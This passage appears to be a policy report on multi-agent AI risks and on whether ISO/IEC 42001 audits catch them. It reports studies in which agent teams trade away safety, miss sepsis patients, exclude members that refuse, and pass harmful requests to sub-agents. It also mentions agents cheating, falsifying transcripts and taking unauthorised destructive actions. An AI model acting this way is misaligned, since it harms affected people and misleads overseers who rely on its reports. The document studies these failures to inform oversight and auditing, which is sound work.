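*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. In ten of them, the agents acted as a consultancy answering a client's request, such as how a regional bank could increase its profits. Each request was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. An AI grader scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

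With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than groups of agents did, while the groups did better on business goals. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters also found a gap when they judged 74 proposals without knowing whether a single agent or a group had written each one, although their scores correlated only moderately with the AI grader's (0.57).

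The groups also tended to exclude agents that refused. If some agents declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mostly from those that had agreed. This could surprise a company that had tested each agent, found that it sometimes refused harmful work, and reasonably expected a group to refuse more often because any member could object. Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic scenarios in which a model that behaves well on its own does not do so in a group, not that every model shows this gap.

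*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with newer models and tried to find the cause. In one task, a lone agent and a team of agents each built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager, which split the job into eight parts, and eight programmers. Both programs had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

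They could not do both. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a perfect program that treated only the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would have cost $1,445 per patient. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up. A second task created a similar conflict for a news recommender, which had to attract many views while avoiding misinformation. The table shows how the safety score changed, in percentage points, when a team replaced a single agent.

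| Claude model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | between −12 and −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | between −12 and −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | between −12 and −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 | between −12 and −17 |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the drop on the first task means missing an average of 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients, but it had the smallest gap on the second task. An operator could not have predicted either result from how the model behaved on its own, and a team's good result on one task would have been a poor guide to its result on the other.

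On the sepsis task, much of the gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers in the team tended to stay within their own part of the job. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, the lone agent scored about 24 points higher on safety. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, seen the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points. Another AI model labeled the agents' actions from the transcripts, so the labels may contain errors. On the news task, the same explanation held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

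Giving one programmer authority over the whole program's safety, along with a written definition of "safe", helped most. In most cases, this brought the teams back to about the level of a lone agent. Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. This is a problem for any company that counts mutual review among its controls.

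### When one agent hands the task to another

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 requests for harmful help. First a single agent received each request. Then a lead agent received it and could pass all or part of it to a second agent running on the same model. The second agent saw only what the lead agent sent.

| Model | Single agent complied in full | Lead agent passed on the harmful intent | Second agent carried out its instruction in full |
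|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 65.3% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 30.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 24.5% | 2.0% | 28.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 6.1% | 4.1% |

Ying and colleagues compare the first column with the last and conclude that delegation amplifies harm for most of the models. The comparison has two weaknesses. The lead agents were under pressure to finish the job, such as a deadline, and the single agents were not, so the effect of delegation can't be separated from the effect of pressure. In the last column, an instruction also counts as carried out in full even when the lead agent had first removed the harmful part.

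The second problem makes a large difference for some models. DeepSeek's lead agent removed the harmful intent on 24.5% of tasks. Even if the second agent carried out all of those instructions harmlessly, it still fully executed a harmful instruction on at least 53% of tasks, well above the single agent's 30.6%. Qwen's lead agent removed the harmful intent on 51% of tasks, so the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 12%, below the single agent's rate. Harmless executions could therefore account for most or all of Qwen's apparent rise from 14.3% to 63.3%.

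A better-supported finding is that models with similar refusal rates when tested alone behaved differently in pairs. As single agents, Claude refused 59% of the requests and Qwen refused 57%. As lead agents, Claude passed on the harmful intent on 6% of tasks and Qwen on 31%. Claude's pair was also safer than Claude alone, because the pair had two chances to refuse. Connecting agents can evidently reduce harm as well as increase it, and single-agent refusal rates did not predict which would happen.

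### How far the evidence reaches

How worrying all this is today depends partly on how many organisations have connected agents, and the evidence on that is thin. Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose in mid-2026, but they relied on consultations with a selection of people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and start-ups rather than a survey. They thank ten people for these consultations and describe the result as a snapshot of a quickly changing market. Even among start-ups, which might be expected to take more risks, most of those they knew of supplied agents that do tightly limited jobs.

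That finding should lower estimates of how much harm interacting agents are doing in ordinary businesses. The two detailed incidents occurred outside such businesses, one in a benchmark run by an AI company and the other in a public demonstration. But a count of deliberately connected agents would have left out the OpenAI group. It would also leave out consumers' agents, and Reid and colleagues report that these are starting to use customer-facing services.

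Many of the failures started with a fault in one agent, which supports the case for component-level assessment. The OpenAI agents were already trying to cheat, and o3 was already making things up. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues attacked autonomous agents in a live laboratory over several weeks. According to Srinivasan and colleagues' summary, they recorded agents complying with unauthorised requests and taking destructive actions that affected whole systems. A test of one agent could probably find that it tends to obey people who have no authority over it. Reid and colleagues accept that many of the failures they examine, though not all, began with a single agent. Better agents would prevent some of these failures. The sepsis results are the main reason to doubt that they would prevent nearly all of them, since the most capable model had the widest gap between its results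 as a single agent and as a team.

The laboratory results may also overstate the problem. Shen and colleagues chose tasks to bring out conflicts between profit and ethics, and Srinivasan and colleagues gave their agents two goals that could not both be met. A company that set achievable goals might see a much smaller gap, or none. Most of the evidence that groups behave worse comes from Claude models. Srinivasan and colleagues found smaller gaps on the consulting tasks for most models newer than Opus 4.1.

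People can also give agents impossible goals outside experiments. Roughly a third of ExploitGym's tasks were impossible, although its developers did not intend any to be. A retailer could make the same mistake by telling its purchasing agent never to run out of a product and never to hold more than four weeks' stock, when the supplier sometimes takes six weeks to deliver.

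## Does ISO/IEC 42001 require anyone to look for interaction hazards?

No requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions one AI system acting on another. The standard does require every organisation that follows it to assess the risks of its AI, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that duty covers interactions between agents. The answer depends largely on the exact wording. India adopted the standard without changes, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the whole text. European standards bodies adopted the same text in March 2026 "without any modification", according to the copy on iTeh, so the wording is still current.

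In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Notes under a clause add no requirements. To fault the retailer under the standard, an auditor therefore needs to find a "shall" that the retailer has failed to meet. The ordering loop, in which the purchasing agent and the supplier's sales agent amplify each other's overreactions, is a good test case.

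### Context and scope

The retailer first works out which external and internal issues affect its AI management system (clause 4.1). It must consider what its AI systems are for and determine its role towards each, such as developer, provider or user. Gierl (2026), in *ISO 42001*, an article from the audit firm Schellman, notes that this duty sets the standard apart from other ISO frameworks. The roles don't fit the supplier's sales agent very well, because the retailer neither develops nor provides that agent, and it is debatable whether asking an agent for a quote counts as using it.

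The retailer must also identify relevant interested parties and decide which of their requirements to address (4.2). An interested party is any person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, or be affected by it, so the supplier qualifies. Notes to clause 4.1 suggest considering contractual obligations and the competitive landscape, so a careful team could examine the trading agreement and competitors' pricing agents.

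The retailer then sets the scope of its management system (4.3). It must consider the issues and requirements it has just identified, and document the scope. But no rule requires agents that act on one another to be in the same scope. The retailer could include forecasting and refunds but leave out purchasing and pricing, or it could certify its purchasing department alone. Under a note in the version on iTeh, "organization" would then mean only the purchasing department. That would make the retailer's own pricing team an outside party.

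The sales agent will be outside the boundary in any case, because the supplier governs it. The retailer can still bring its own side of the connection into scope, including the purchasing agent, the messages it exchanges and the terms of the trading agreement.

### Risk assessment

The general duty to assess risk is in clause 6.1. The retailer must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It must then establish an assessment process that does the following:

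- gives "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated
- identifies risks that "aid or prevent" achieving the retailer's AI objectives
- assesses the potential consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, and a realistic likelihood where applicable
- compares the risks with the criteria and ranks them for treatment

The method is up to the retailer. It could write its agents' assumptions and guarantees side by side, or it could give each team a form to fill in about its own agent. A note to clause 6.1.1 comes closest to addressing this choice. When a management system covers several AI systems, the organisation determines opportunities and uses for "each AI system or groupings of AI systems". The retailer may therefore assess its agents as a group, but because of the "or", it may also assess them one at a time. (The note refers to "opportunities and uses" rather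 than risks, which makes it even less useful to an auditor.)

Whether the loop counts as a risk can depend on the objectives, which the retailer also chooses. If one objective is to keep stock below four weeks' sales, the loop threatens it, and a sound process ought to identify the loop. If the only purchasing objective is to place 95% of orders without human help, the loop could run for weeks without threatening that objective.

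Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, while EU law is about risk to people outside it. This overstates the difference, because the standard's risk assessment must cover consequences for individuals and societies, and a separate impact assessment also covers them. But the process does start with the organisation, since the clause identifies risks by their effect on the organisation's objectives.

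That starting point matters for the two pricing agents that learn to keep prices high, because the retailer profits from the high prices. Read literally, the standard covers this case, because a risk can "aid" an objective as well as prevent it. The retailer should then list the high prices as a risk and assess their effect on customers. But a risk team could easily fail to see rising profits as a risk.

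### Treatment and the statement of applicability

The standard requires much more once somebody has identified a risk. Under clause 6.1.3, the retailer must choose controls and compare them with the list in Annex A to check that it has not left out any necessary ones. It must also produce a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. By the standard's definition, this statement must reflect all identified risks. Managers must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

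If a member of the risk team writes down that orders and delivery times might amplify each other, the retailer needs either a control, such as a cap on how fast orders can grow, or a manager who will accept the risk. If nobody writes it down, the main remaining check at this stage is the comparison with Annex A. That comparison would not reveal the gap, because Annex A contains no control specifically for interactions between AI systems.

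### Impact assessment

Clause 6.1.4 requires the retailer to assess how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. This assessment must take into account "the specific technical and societal context" of the deployment, and the retailer must consider the results in its risk assessment.

This requirement probably gives an auditor the best basis for asking about interactions. The purchasing agent's technical context clearly includes the forecast it reads and the sales agent it trades with. But the retailer could argue that it took the context into account by naming the sales agent as a source of quotes. The clause does not require it to work out how the two agents respond to each other.

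This assessment could also legitimately omit the loop, because a warehouse full of unwanted stock costs the retailer money but may not noticeably harm any individual or group.

### After the agents go live

The retailer must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes "are proposed or occur" (8.2). Connecting the purchasing agent to a new supplier might well be a significant change, but the standard does not define "significant". If the supplier replaces the model behind its sales agent, a significant change may have occurred without the retailer hearing about it. The corresponding rule for impact assessments (8.4) mentions only proposed changes. That may be a drafting accident, but read literally, the rule would not cover the supplier's change even if the retailer found out about it.

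The retailer must also control externally provided products and services that are relevant to its management system (8.1), and monitor its performance (9.1). It decides what is relevant, what to measure, how and when. If it monitors each agent against that agent's own limit, it can miss the loop, because every order may be below €50,000 and every price within 15% of the list price. A chart of orders against sales would reveal the problem much sooner, since an excess of 100 units grows to about 206 by the fifth round.

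Internal audits must check whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements (9.2). If the retailer's procedures require a joint assessment of connected agents, skipping one becomes a nonconformity (a failure to fulfil a requirement). Without such a rule, an internal auditor could reasonably check four separate files and find them complete.

Senior managers must then review the audit results, monitoring results, nonconformities and relevant outside changes (9.3). They would probably not learn about the loop from this review unless someone had already measured or recorded it.

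Corrective action (10.2) is more promising, but only a nonconformity triggers it, and a loss may not count as one. If both agents stay within their limits, a warehouse of unwanted stock need not be a nonconformity unless it breaks a rule the retailer has set, such as keeping stock below four weeks' sales. If it does, the retailer must evaluate whether it needs to eliminate the cause, which includes determining what the cause was and whether similar problems exist or could occur. A proper investigation would find the loop and look for others. This may be the standard's best tool against interaction hazards, although the retailer would use it only after the first such hazard had caused some damage.

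### The controls in Annex A

Annex A lists 38 controls, and the retailer can exclude those it does not need if it justifies doing so. Annex B gives guidance on each control, which the retailer must consider when implementing its controls, but it does not have to document or justify which parts it follows. Most of the material that could help with interactions is in Annex B.

| Control | What it requires | Relevant guidance in Annex B |
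|---|---|---|
| Resource documentation (A.4.2) | Identify and document the resources that AI activities need | Data flow and architecture diagrams can help |
| Impacts on people and society (A.5.4, A.5.5) | Assess and document potential impacts throughout the life cycle | Consider how the overall system functions |
| Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | Define and document measures, with criteria for using them | Plan to evaluate the components and the whole AI system |
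| Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Define what ongoing operation needs, including monitoring | Watch for changes in live data and identify how metrics depend on one another |
| Technical documentation (A.6.2.7) | Give interested parties the documentation they need | Can include assumptions about data and related software |
| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Keep logs, at least while the system is in use | Can record outputs outside the intended range |
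| Allocating responsibilities (A.10.2) | Divide responsibilities among the organisation, partners, suppliers, customers and third parties | Document every party in the system's life cycle |
| Suppliers (A.10.3) | Ensure that the use of suppliers' products and services fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI | Document how AI components fit together |

The guidance on verification comes closest to a joint test. If the retailer treated its four agents as one AI system, evaluating "the whole AI system" would mean running them together. But this is only an example of what an organisation could include, and the guidance refers to risks to individuals, groups and societies, not to the retailer's costs.

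If the forecasting team documented its agent's assumption that prices are fixed, and the pricing team documented that its agent changes them frequently, the documentation control could expose the mismatch. But no control requires anyone to compare the two documents.

The controls on third parties have limited relevance to the loop. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes suppliers of datasets, models, software components and complete AI systems. The retailer's supplier sells goods, and its sales agent trades with the retailer but isn't part of the retailer's AI. The retailer could still apply the control, because its wording, "services, products or materials", is broad enough. The guidance recommends requiring corrective action if a supplier's AI does not perform as intended or has unacceptable effects on people. But the sales agent is performing as intended, because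 an overreaction of 5% is within the supplier's tolerance. The competitor's pricing agent falls outside these controls because the competitor has no role in the retailer's AI systems.

### What the guidance standards add

ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, offers more detail but contains guidance rather than requirements. Notes in ISO/IEC 42001 refer readers to it for more on risk sources and for ways to analyse impacts on the organisation, individuals and societies within one process. Nannini and colleagues conclude that ISO/IEC 23894 does not account for risks that cascade from agent to agent or that arise from components that each comply with the rules. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 lists seven risk sources, ranging from hardware faults to immature technology, but interaction between AI systems is not among them. The nearest entry is "complexity of environment", with autonomous driving as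 the example.

The newer standard, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), explains when and how to assess the effects of "an AI system and its foreseeable applications" on individuals and societies. Its contents list includes the complexity of the deployment environment, directly affected and other interested parties, and system failures, as well as an annex on use with ISO/IEC 42001 and an example template. A retailer that followed these headings would at least have an obvious place to record what it knew about the sales agent.

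But Nannini and colleagues found that ISO/IEC 42005 provides no method for assessing combined agents. In their example, a lead agent delegates work to specialised agents. Each specialised agent can affect people missing from the lead agent's assessment, because the lead agent's stated purpose doesn't describe the specialised agents' specific actions. If those agents delegate further, the problem repeats at every level.

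The same difficulty can arise without a lead agent. Suppose the retailer's inflated orders use up the supplier's stock, and a small shop that buys from the same supplier runs out. The retailer's assessment of its purchasing agent would probably not mention the shop. The supplier's assessment of its sales agent might mention it, but only as a customer that receives quotes. Both companies could complete their assessments carefully and still miss the harm to the shop.

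### One AI system or four?

Many of the standard's duties concern "an AI system" or "the AI system", so their scope depends heavily on what counts as one. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its AI vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, which Nannini and colleagues report is being amended and is expected to address definitions of AI agents. For now, the retailer has considerable freedom to decide whether it has one AI system or four.

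If the retailer treats the four agents as one system, the interactions between them are part of how that system works. An impact assessment that ignored them would describe the deployment incompletely, and an auditor would have good grounds to object. If the retailer treats them as four systems, the other three agents are only part of each system's surroundings. The requirements are the same either way, but the retailer has much less to do if it counts four systems. It also has a practical reason to do so, because it already has four teams, four sets of tests and four approvals.

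Even treating the agents as one system would not solve the ordering-loop problem, because the sales agent belongs to another company. To include it, the retailer would need to assess a system it only partly governs, and none of the clauses explains how.

### Does the general duty suffice?

Defenders of the standard can argue that it already covers interactions because it covers risk in general. The 2023 text doesn't mention prompt injection either, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model, yet an auditor would probably not accept a web-browsing agent's risk assessment if it left prompt injection out. Defenders can also argue that leaving out particular hazards is a strength, because a list would soon be out of date and a small firm with a single chatbot has no use for a compulsory analysis of agent interactions. A retailer whose agents trade with one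 another does need that analysis, and defenders would say that its risk assessment cannot produce "valid" results without it.

The US standards institute NIST offers some support for this view. It has matched the items in its AI risk framework with clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One item calls for ways to track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", and NIST matches it with the repeated risk and impact assessments and with clause 4.4. But "emergent" may just mean "new" here, and matching two topics does not show that meeting one requirement satisfies the other. Clause 4.4 mentions interactions, but only those between an organisation's management processes.

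Critics can reply that an organisation can meet this duty without looking for interaction hazards, because the duty comes with no method and no required unit of analysis. The retailer could submit four careful risk assessments, four impact assessments and a well-argued statement of applicability, all produced by the same repeatable process. None of these documents would need to discuss what happens when the purchasing agent and the sales agent respond to each other. An auditor might find that unsatisfactory but would struggle to name the requirement the retailer had broken.

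The critics also have a good answer to the comparison with prompt injection. A team that assesses each agent separately has a fair chance of finding a vulnerability to prompt injection, but no chance of finding an emergent risk. Leaving a hazard unnamed therefore does more harm when the usual assessment covers too little of the system to reveal it.

A standard can require organisations to assess connected agents together without prescribing how. ISO/IEC 42001 already takes this approach to risk assessment in general, so it could include a similar rule for interactions even though there is no accepted method for assessing them. Defenders of the standard could reasonably argue that it should not require a technique that does not exist, since Nannini and colleagues themselves treat a risk taxonomy for combined AI systems as a subject for future research.

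The critics have the better argument about what the text requires. ISO/IEC 42001 permits the retailer to search for interaction hazards, and several of its clauses offer a good place to do so, but it does not generally require that search. It requires action in narrower circumstances, such as when someone has already identified the hazard, when the retailer's own rules call for a joint assessment, or when an interaction has caused a nonconformity. A strict auditor might ask for more, citing "valid" results or the "technical context", but another could accept the four separate files without misreading the standard.

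A certificate therefore cannot, by itself, show that an auditor has verified such a search.

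## What does a certification auditor examine, and what stays out of view?

An auditor can ask about interacting agents even where ISO/IEC 42001 does not clearly require analyzing them, so the value of a certificate also depends on how auditors work. Auditors follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 and its AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces most of both standards.

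### From application to renewal

Suppose the retailer wants a certificate that covers its four agents. In its application, the retailer states the scope it wants, describes its sites, processes and staff, and lists any outsourced work that affects conformity. The certifier checks that it is competent to do the audit and picks a team. It also asks whether the retailer needs to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit properly without that material, the audit has to wait until the retailer grants access.

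The retailer proposes the scope, but ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". The certifier must also ensure that the retailer's risk assessment includes interfaces with services or activities not entirely within the scope, such as IT systems connected to another organisation's.

That rule gives an auditor a better basis for asking about the supplier's sales agent than most of ISO/IEC 42001 does. An auditor should not accept a risk assessment that omits the connection between the two agents. But one line saying that the sales agent might send a wrong quote would arguably be enough to include it, even if nobody had worked out how the agents respond to each other.

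The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the retailer's policies, risk assessments and statement of applicability to see how it designed its management system. They also check whether the retailer is carrying out internal audits and management reviews, according to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by the US accreditation body IAS. Sigman, an auditor at Schellman, writes in *Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* (2025) that this stage typically takes one or two days.

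Stage 2 typically takes one to three weeks. The auditors check whether the management system works in practice and whether the retailer follows its own rules. They interview staff, observe activities and sample records. For example, an auditor might ask the head of pricing how she approves a change to her agent's limit, then pull a few past approvals to see whether she did it that way.

Auditors must tie any nonconformity they find to a specific requirement and to evidence. They may not suggest its cause or recommend a solution, because certifiers must stay independent of the systems they judge. An auditor who suspected the ordering loop could record an "opportunity for improvement" in how the retailer assesses connected agents, but could not tell the retailer to cap order growth. If the evidence pointed to an immediate and significant risk, the lead auditor would have to report it to the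 retailer.

People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify. The retailer must first correct any major nonconformity, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one. The certificate states its scope, its expiry date and the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

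The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return for surveillance visits in the first and second years, the first within 12 months of the certification decision. These visits need not cover the whole system, but auditors always review internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities and changes. Sigman says they also check a sample of the Annex A controls. In the third year, a recertification audit examines the whole system again. The certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint or respond to a change.

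### How long auditors get, and what they must know

The calculation of audit time starts from the number of people who work on AI. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a page by the audit firm Sensiba, gives figures that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. An organisation with 11 to 15 people working on AI gets 4 auditor days (one auditor working for one day) if it only uses AI, and 8 if it has several roles, such as developing and using it. The method predates AI audits. European Accreditation's *Question 35.3 ISO 27001 ISMS calculation of audit time* (2018) quotes the rules for information-security audits, which also start from the number of people.

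Suppose 12 of the retailer's staff work on AI and the retailer has several roles, so the base audit time is 8 days, or 64 hours. Its four agents form six pairs, so auditors who examined only pairs would have more than ten hours for each. If the same 12 people ran 20 agents, there would be 190 pairs and about 20 minutes for each. Nobody would divide an audit this way, and many pairs would not matter, but the base time is the same in both cases. If the retailer replaced two of the 12 people with a monitoring agent, the base time would fall to 6.5 days.

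Certifiers adjust the base audit time. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, scores sensitive uses, third-party arrangements and the complexity of the AI systems, then raises or lowers the time by a percentage. A certifier could choose to count the links between agents as complexity, but even a 25% increase would bring the time per pair of agents to only 25 minutes. *Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (2026), from the Italian accreditation body Accredia, also leaves some discretion, making each certifier responsible for choosing between two calculation methods in ISO/IEC 42006 according to risk.

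The competence rules are fairly demanding but do not mention agents or interactions between AI systems. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of practical experience in IT or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. The team must collectively understand machine learning, software development, and risk and impact assessment. A team leader normally needs experience of at least three audits, supervised by someone who has already done three against ISO/IEC 42001. For up to two years after 2025, the year these rules were published, information-security audits can substitute for AI ones.

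The certifier must also set criteria for the client's "technical area", which can be a field of AI, such as natural language processing, or an application, such as retail. A careful certifier could treat multi-agent systems as a separate technical area, but another could classify the retailer under language processing and retail and send a team that has never examined connected agents. Accredia wants auditors' experience to be current, but its examples are subjects like computer vision, training data and bias. It plans to watch each certifier conduct at least one audit per accreditation cycle, so it will see only a small sample of what auditors ask.

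### Scopes drawn around products and departments

The scopes that large AI companies publish are mostly lists of products. Besides the certificate for its two Copilot services, Microsoft announced one that covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a catalogue of models that customers can build on. The certifier Mastermind issued both certificates, according to the Azure announcement and an earlier notice from Microsoft (2025).

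A customer might build an agent on a Foundry model and have it exchange documents with Microsoft 365 Copilot. A certificate covers each product, but the customer created the connection, and Microsoft makes customers responsible for having their own implementation assessed. This is reasonable because Microsoft can't know what every customer will connect. Still, a buyer who sees two certificates could easily assume someone has examined the combination. The full certificates and reports, which Microsoft keeps on a separate portal, may describe the boundaries more precisely than the product names do.

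The boundary can also depend on the type of account. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products and sends readers to another page for its consumer products, including Claude Code used from a consumer account. That page may list the same credentials, but a company whose employees use both kinds of account would have to check.

Other frameworks work similarly. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, shows which of eight enterprise products are in scope for SOC 2 (an American framework for reporting on security and related controls), ISO/IEC 27001 for security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. Six are in scope for all three. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, are each in scope for two. The matrix has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, so it does not show whether OpenAI holds that certificate. It also has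 no rows for internal research, so it does not show what controls applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face or why the attack happened.

Drawing the scope by department can also hide the source of a problem. Suppose the retailer certifies only its purchasing department. The rule on interfaces should lead the auditor to ask about the forecast, because the purchasing agent reads it. But the pricing agent affects purchasing only by making the forecast wrong, so an auditor who follows the direct connections may never reach the pricing team.

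### Sampling records one at a time

Sampling works well for faults that are visible in a single record. If 1% of orders break a rule, a random sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

The ordering loop is much harder to find this way. Say the retailer has placed ten orders for each of 300 products, and the loop affects only one of them. An auditor must see at least two of that product's orders to notice any growth, and a random sample of 30 from the 3,000 orders has less than a 0.5% chance of containing two. Reading all ten orders for three products takes the same effort and has a 1% chance of including the right product. Even with the right records, an auditor who compares each order with the €50,000 limit will pass them all.

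A better request would be a calculation across all 3,000 orders to find products whose orders grew while their sales did not. The audit rules allow this, because interviews, observation and document review are only the minimum methods. The rules also call for auditors to gather information about interfaces between activities, but they don't require anyone to analyse records in sequence or run the agents together.

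Even direct observation could miss the growth, because an audit may end too soon. If the loop runs once a night, an order takes ten nights to grow fourfold, but two auditors sharing eight days of work could leave after four days. Auditors also rely on the records being honest, which is less safe when agents write them, as the falsified transcripts at OpenAI showed.

### Changes between visits

A deployment can change a great deal in the year between two audit visits. The rates below are invented but not unreasonably high for a company that is still improving its agents.

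| Change | Times a year, per agent | Times a year, four agents |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | 3 | 12 |
| Edited prompt | 26 | 104 |
| Tool or permission added, removed or altered | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 35 | 140 |

If the supplier changes its sales agent at the same rate, the five agents will change a total of 175 times in a year, or about once every two days. The exact combination that existed during the audit would probably be gone within a week. At a tenth of that rate, there would still be 17 or 18 changes a year.

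The retailer must tell its certifier without delay about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard, such as new owners, new key staff or major changes to the system and its processes. Replacing every model might qualify, but editing a prompt almost certainly would not. The auditors review changes at their next visit, but if they look at ten of the retailer's 140 changes, they cover only 7%.

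A small change to one agent can destabilize a loop of connected agents. Suppose the purchasing agent overreacts by 10% and the sales agent underreacts by 10%. The loop's gain is 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99, so deviations slowly shrink. The supplier then edits the sales agent's prompt, and the agent now underreacts by only 5%. It has improved by the supplier's test, but the loop's gain is now 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, so deviations grow.

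A certified organisation is supposed to have a procedure for handling changes, so auditors can reasonably test that procedure instead of inspecting every change. This works for interaction hazards only if the procedure requires an assessment of how each change affects the agents on the other side of the connection, and if the retailer learns of the supplier's changes.

### Agents that belong to someone else

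The certifier's agreement with the retailer gives auditors access to the retailer's staff, records and processes. They can read the trading agreement and the messages the purchasing agent received, but they have no right to see the sales agent's prompt, test results or dealings with other customers.

Certifying the supplier too might not solve the problem, even if both companies used the same certifier. Between them, the auditors at the two companies could learn how strongly each agent overreacts, but a certifier may not disclose information about one client to a third party without that client's written consent, unless the law or another exception in the rules applies. Each company could therefore pass its audit without learning how the other's agent responds.

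The retailer can ask the supplier's certifier for the status and scope of the certificate. For anything more, it has to ask the supplier, which may refuse to share its audit report. The trading agreement could settle this in advance, for example by requiring each company to disclose how its agent responds to changes in orders or delivery times.

### Is an audit meant to find hazards?

Certifiers could fairly object that an audit was never meant to find the hazards itself. ISO/IEC 42006 sets three objectives: to determine whether the management system is effective, to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls from its risk assessment, and to determine whether it has achieved its objectives. The auditors test whether the retailer can find and control its own hazards. They could hardly find them better in eight days than the people who run the agents all year. And if the retailer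 can do this, it will go on finding hazards after the auditors leave, which is worth more than having the auditors find one.

This reply is mostly right, and some of the blind spots are less serious as a result. The long gap between annual visits matters less if the retailer itself checks every change. But the auditors then need evidence that the retailer can find interaction hazards. A full set of risk assessments is weak evidence of this, because a team can fill in every form without ever having found such a hazard.

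A record of a hazard that the retailer found before it caused a loss would be much better evidence. It should show who noticed the problem, how they analysed it and what they changed. An empty record could mean that the retailer has no such hazards or that it never looked.

Interviews could also reveal a good deal with little effort. An auditor could ask the forecasting team what its agent assumes about prices and the pricing team how often its agent changes them. If the answers conflict and neither team knew, the retailer's process has failed to catch the mismatch. If the retailer has had a serious incident, the auditors can trace it to the part of the management system that should have prevented it. ISO/IEC 42006 already requires them to be competent to do this.

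A more direct test is to plant hazards. Someone at the retailer who is independent of the agent teams could build five interaction hazards into a copy of the system, and the auditors could check whether the usual process found them. A process that catches only half of these hazards would find all five about 3% of the time, so a perfect score would be fairly persuasive. It would be less persuasive about hazards that nobody has thought of, because whoever plants a hazard must already know about it.

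The audit rules allow auditors to ask for any of this evidence but don't require them to. The certificate does not list what the auditors examined, so a customer who wants to know whether they asked for it would need to see the audit report.

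## How well have management-system audits found serious hazards in other industries?

Companies have held certificates for managing workplace safety since the 1990s, so researchers have had time to study whether certified workplaces are safer. The evidence is moderately encouraging for everyday injuries, but such studies provide very little evidence about explosions, crashes and other major accidents. Official inquiries into major accidents have described audits and safety documents that missed the hazard or identified a problem that nobody fixed.

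### Everyday injuries

The strongest evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, a management-system standard for workplace health and safety that became the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required organisations to have certain processes, not to achieve certain results. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data on individual workplaces from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The study included roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI.

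Viswanathan and colleagues found that safer firms were more likely to apply for certification, so simply comparing certified workplaces with uncertified ones would be misleading. To separate this selection effect from any improvement after certification, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in the two groups.

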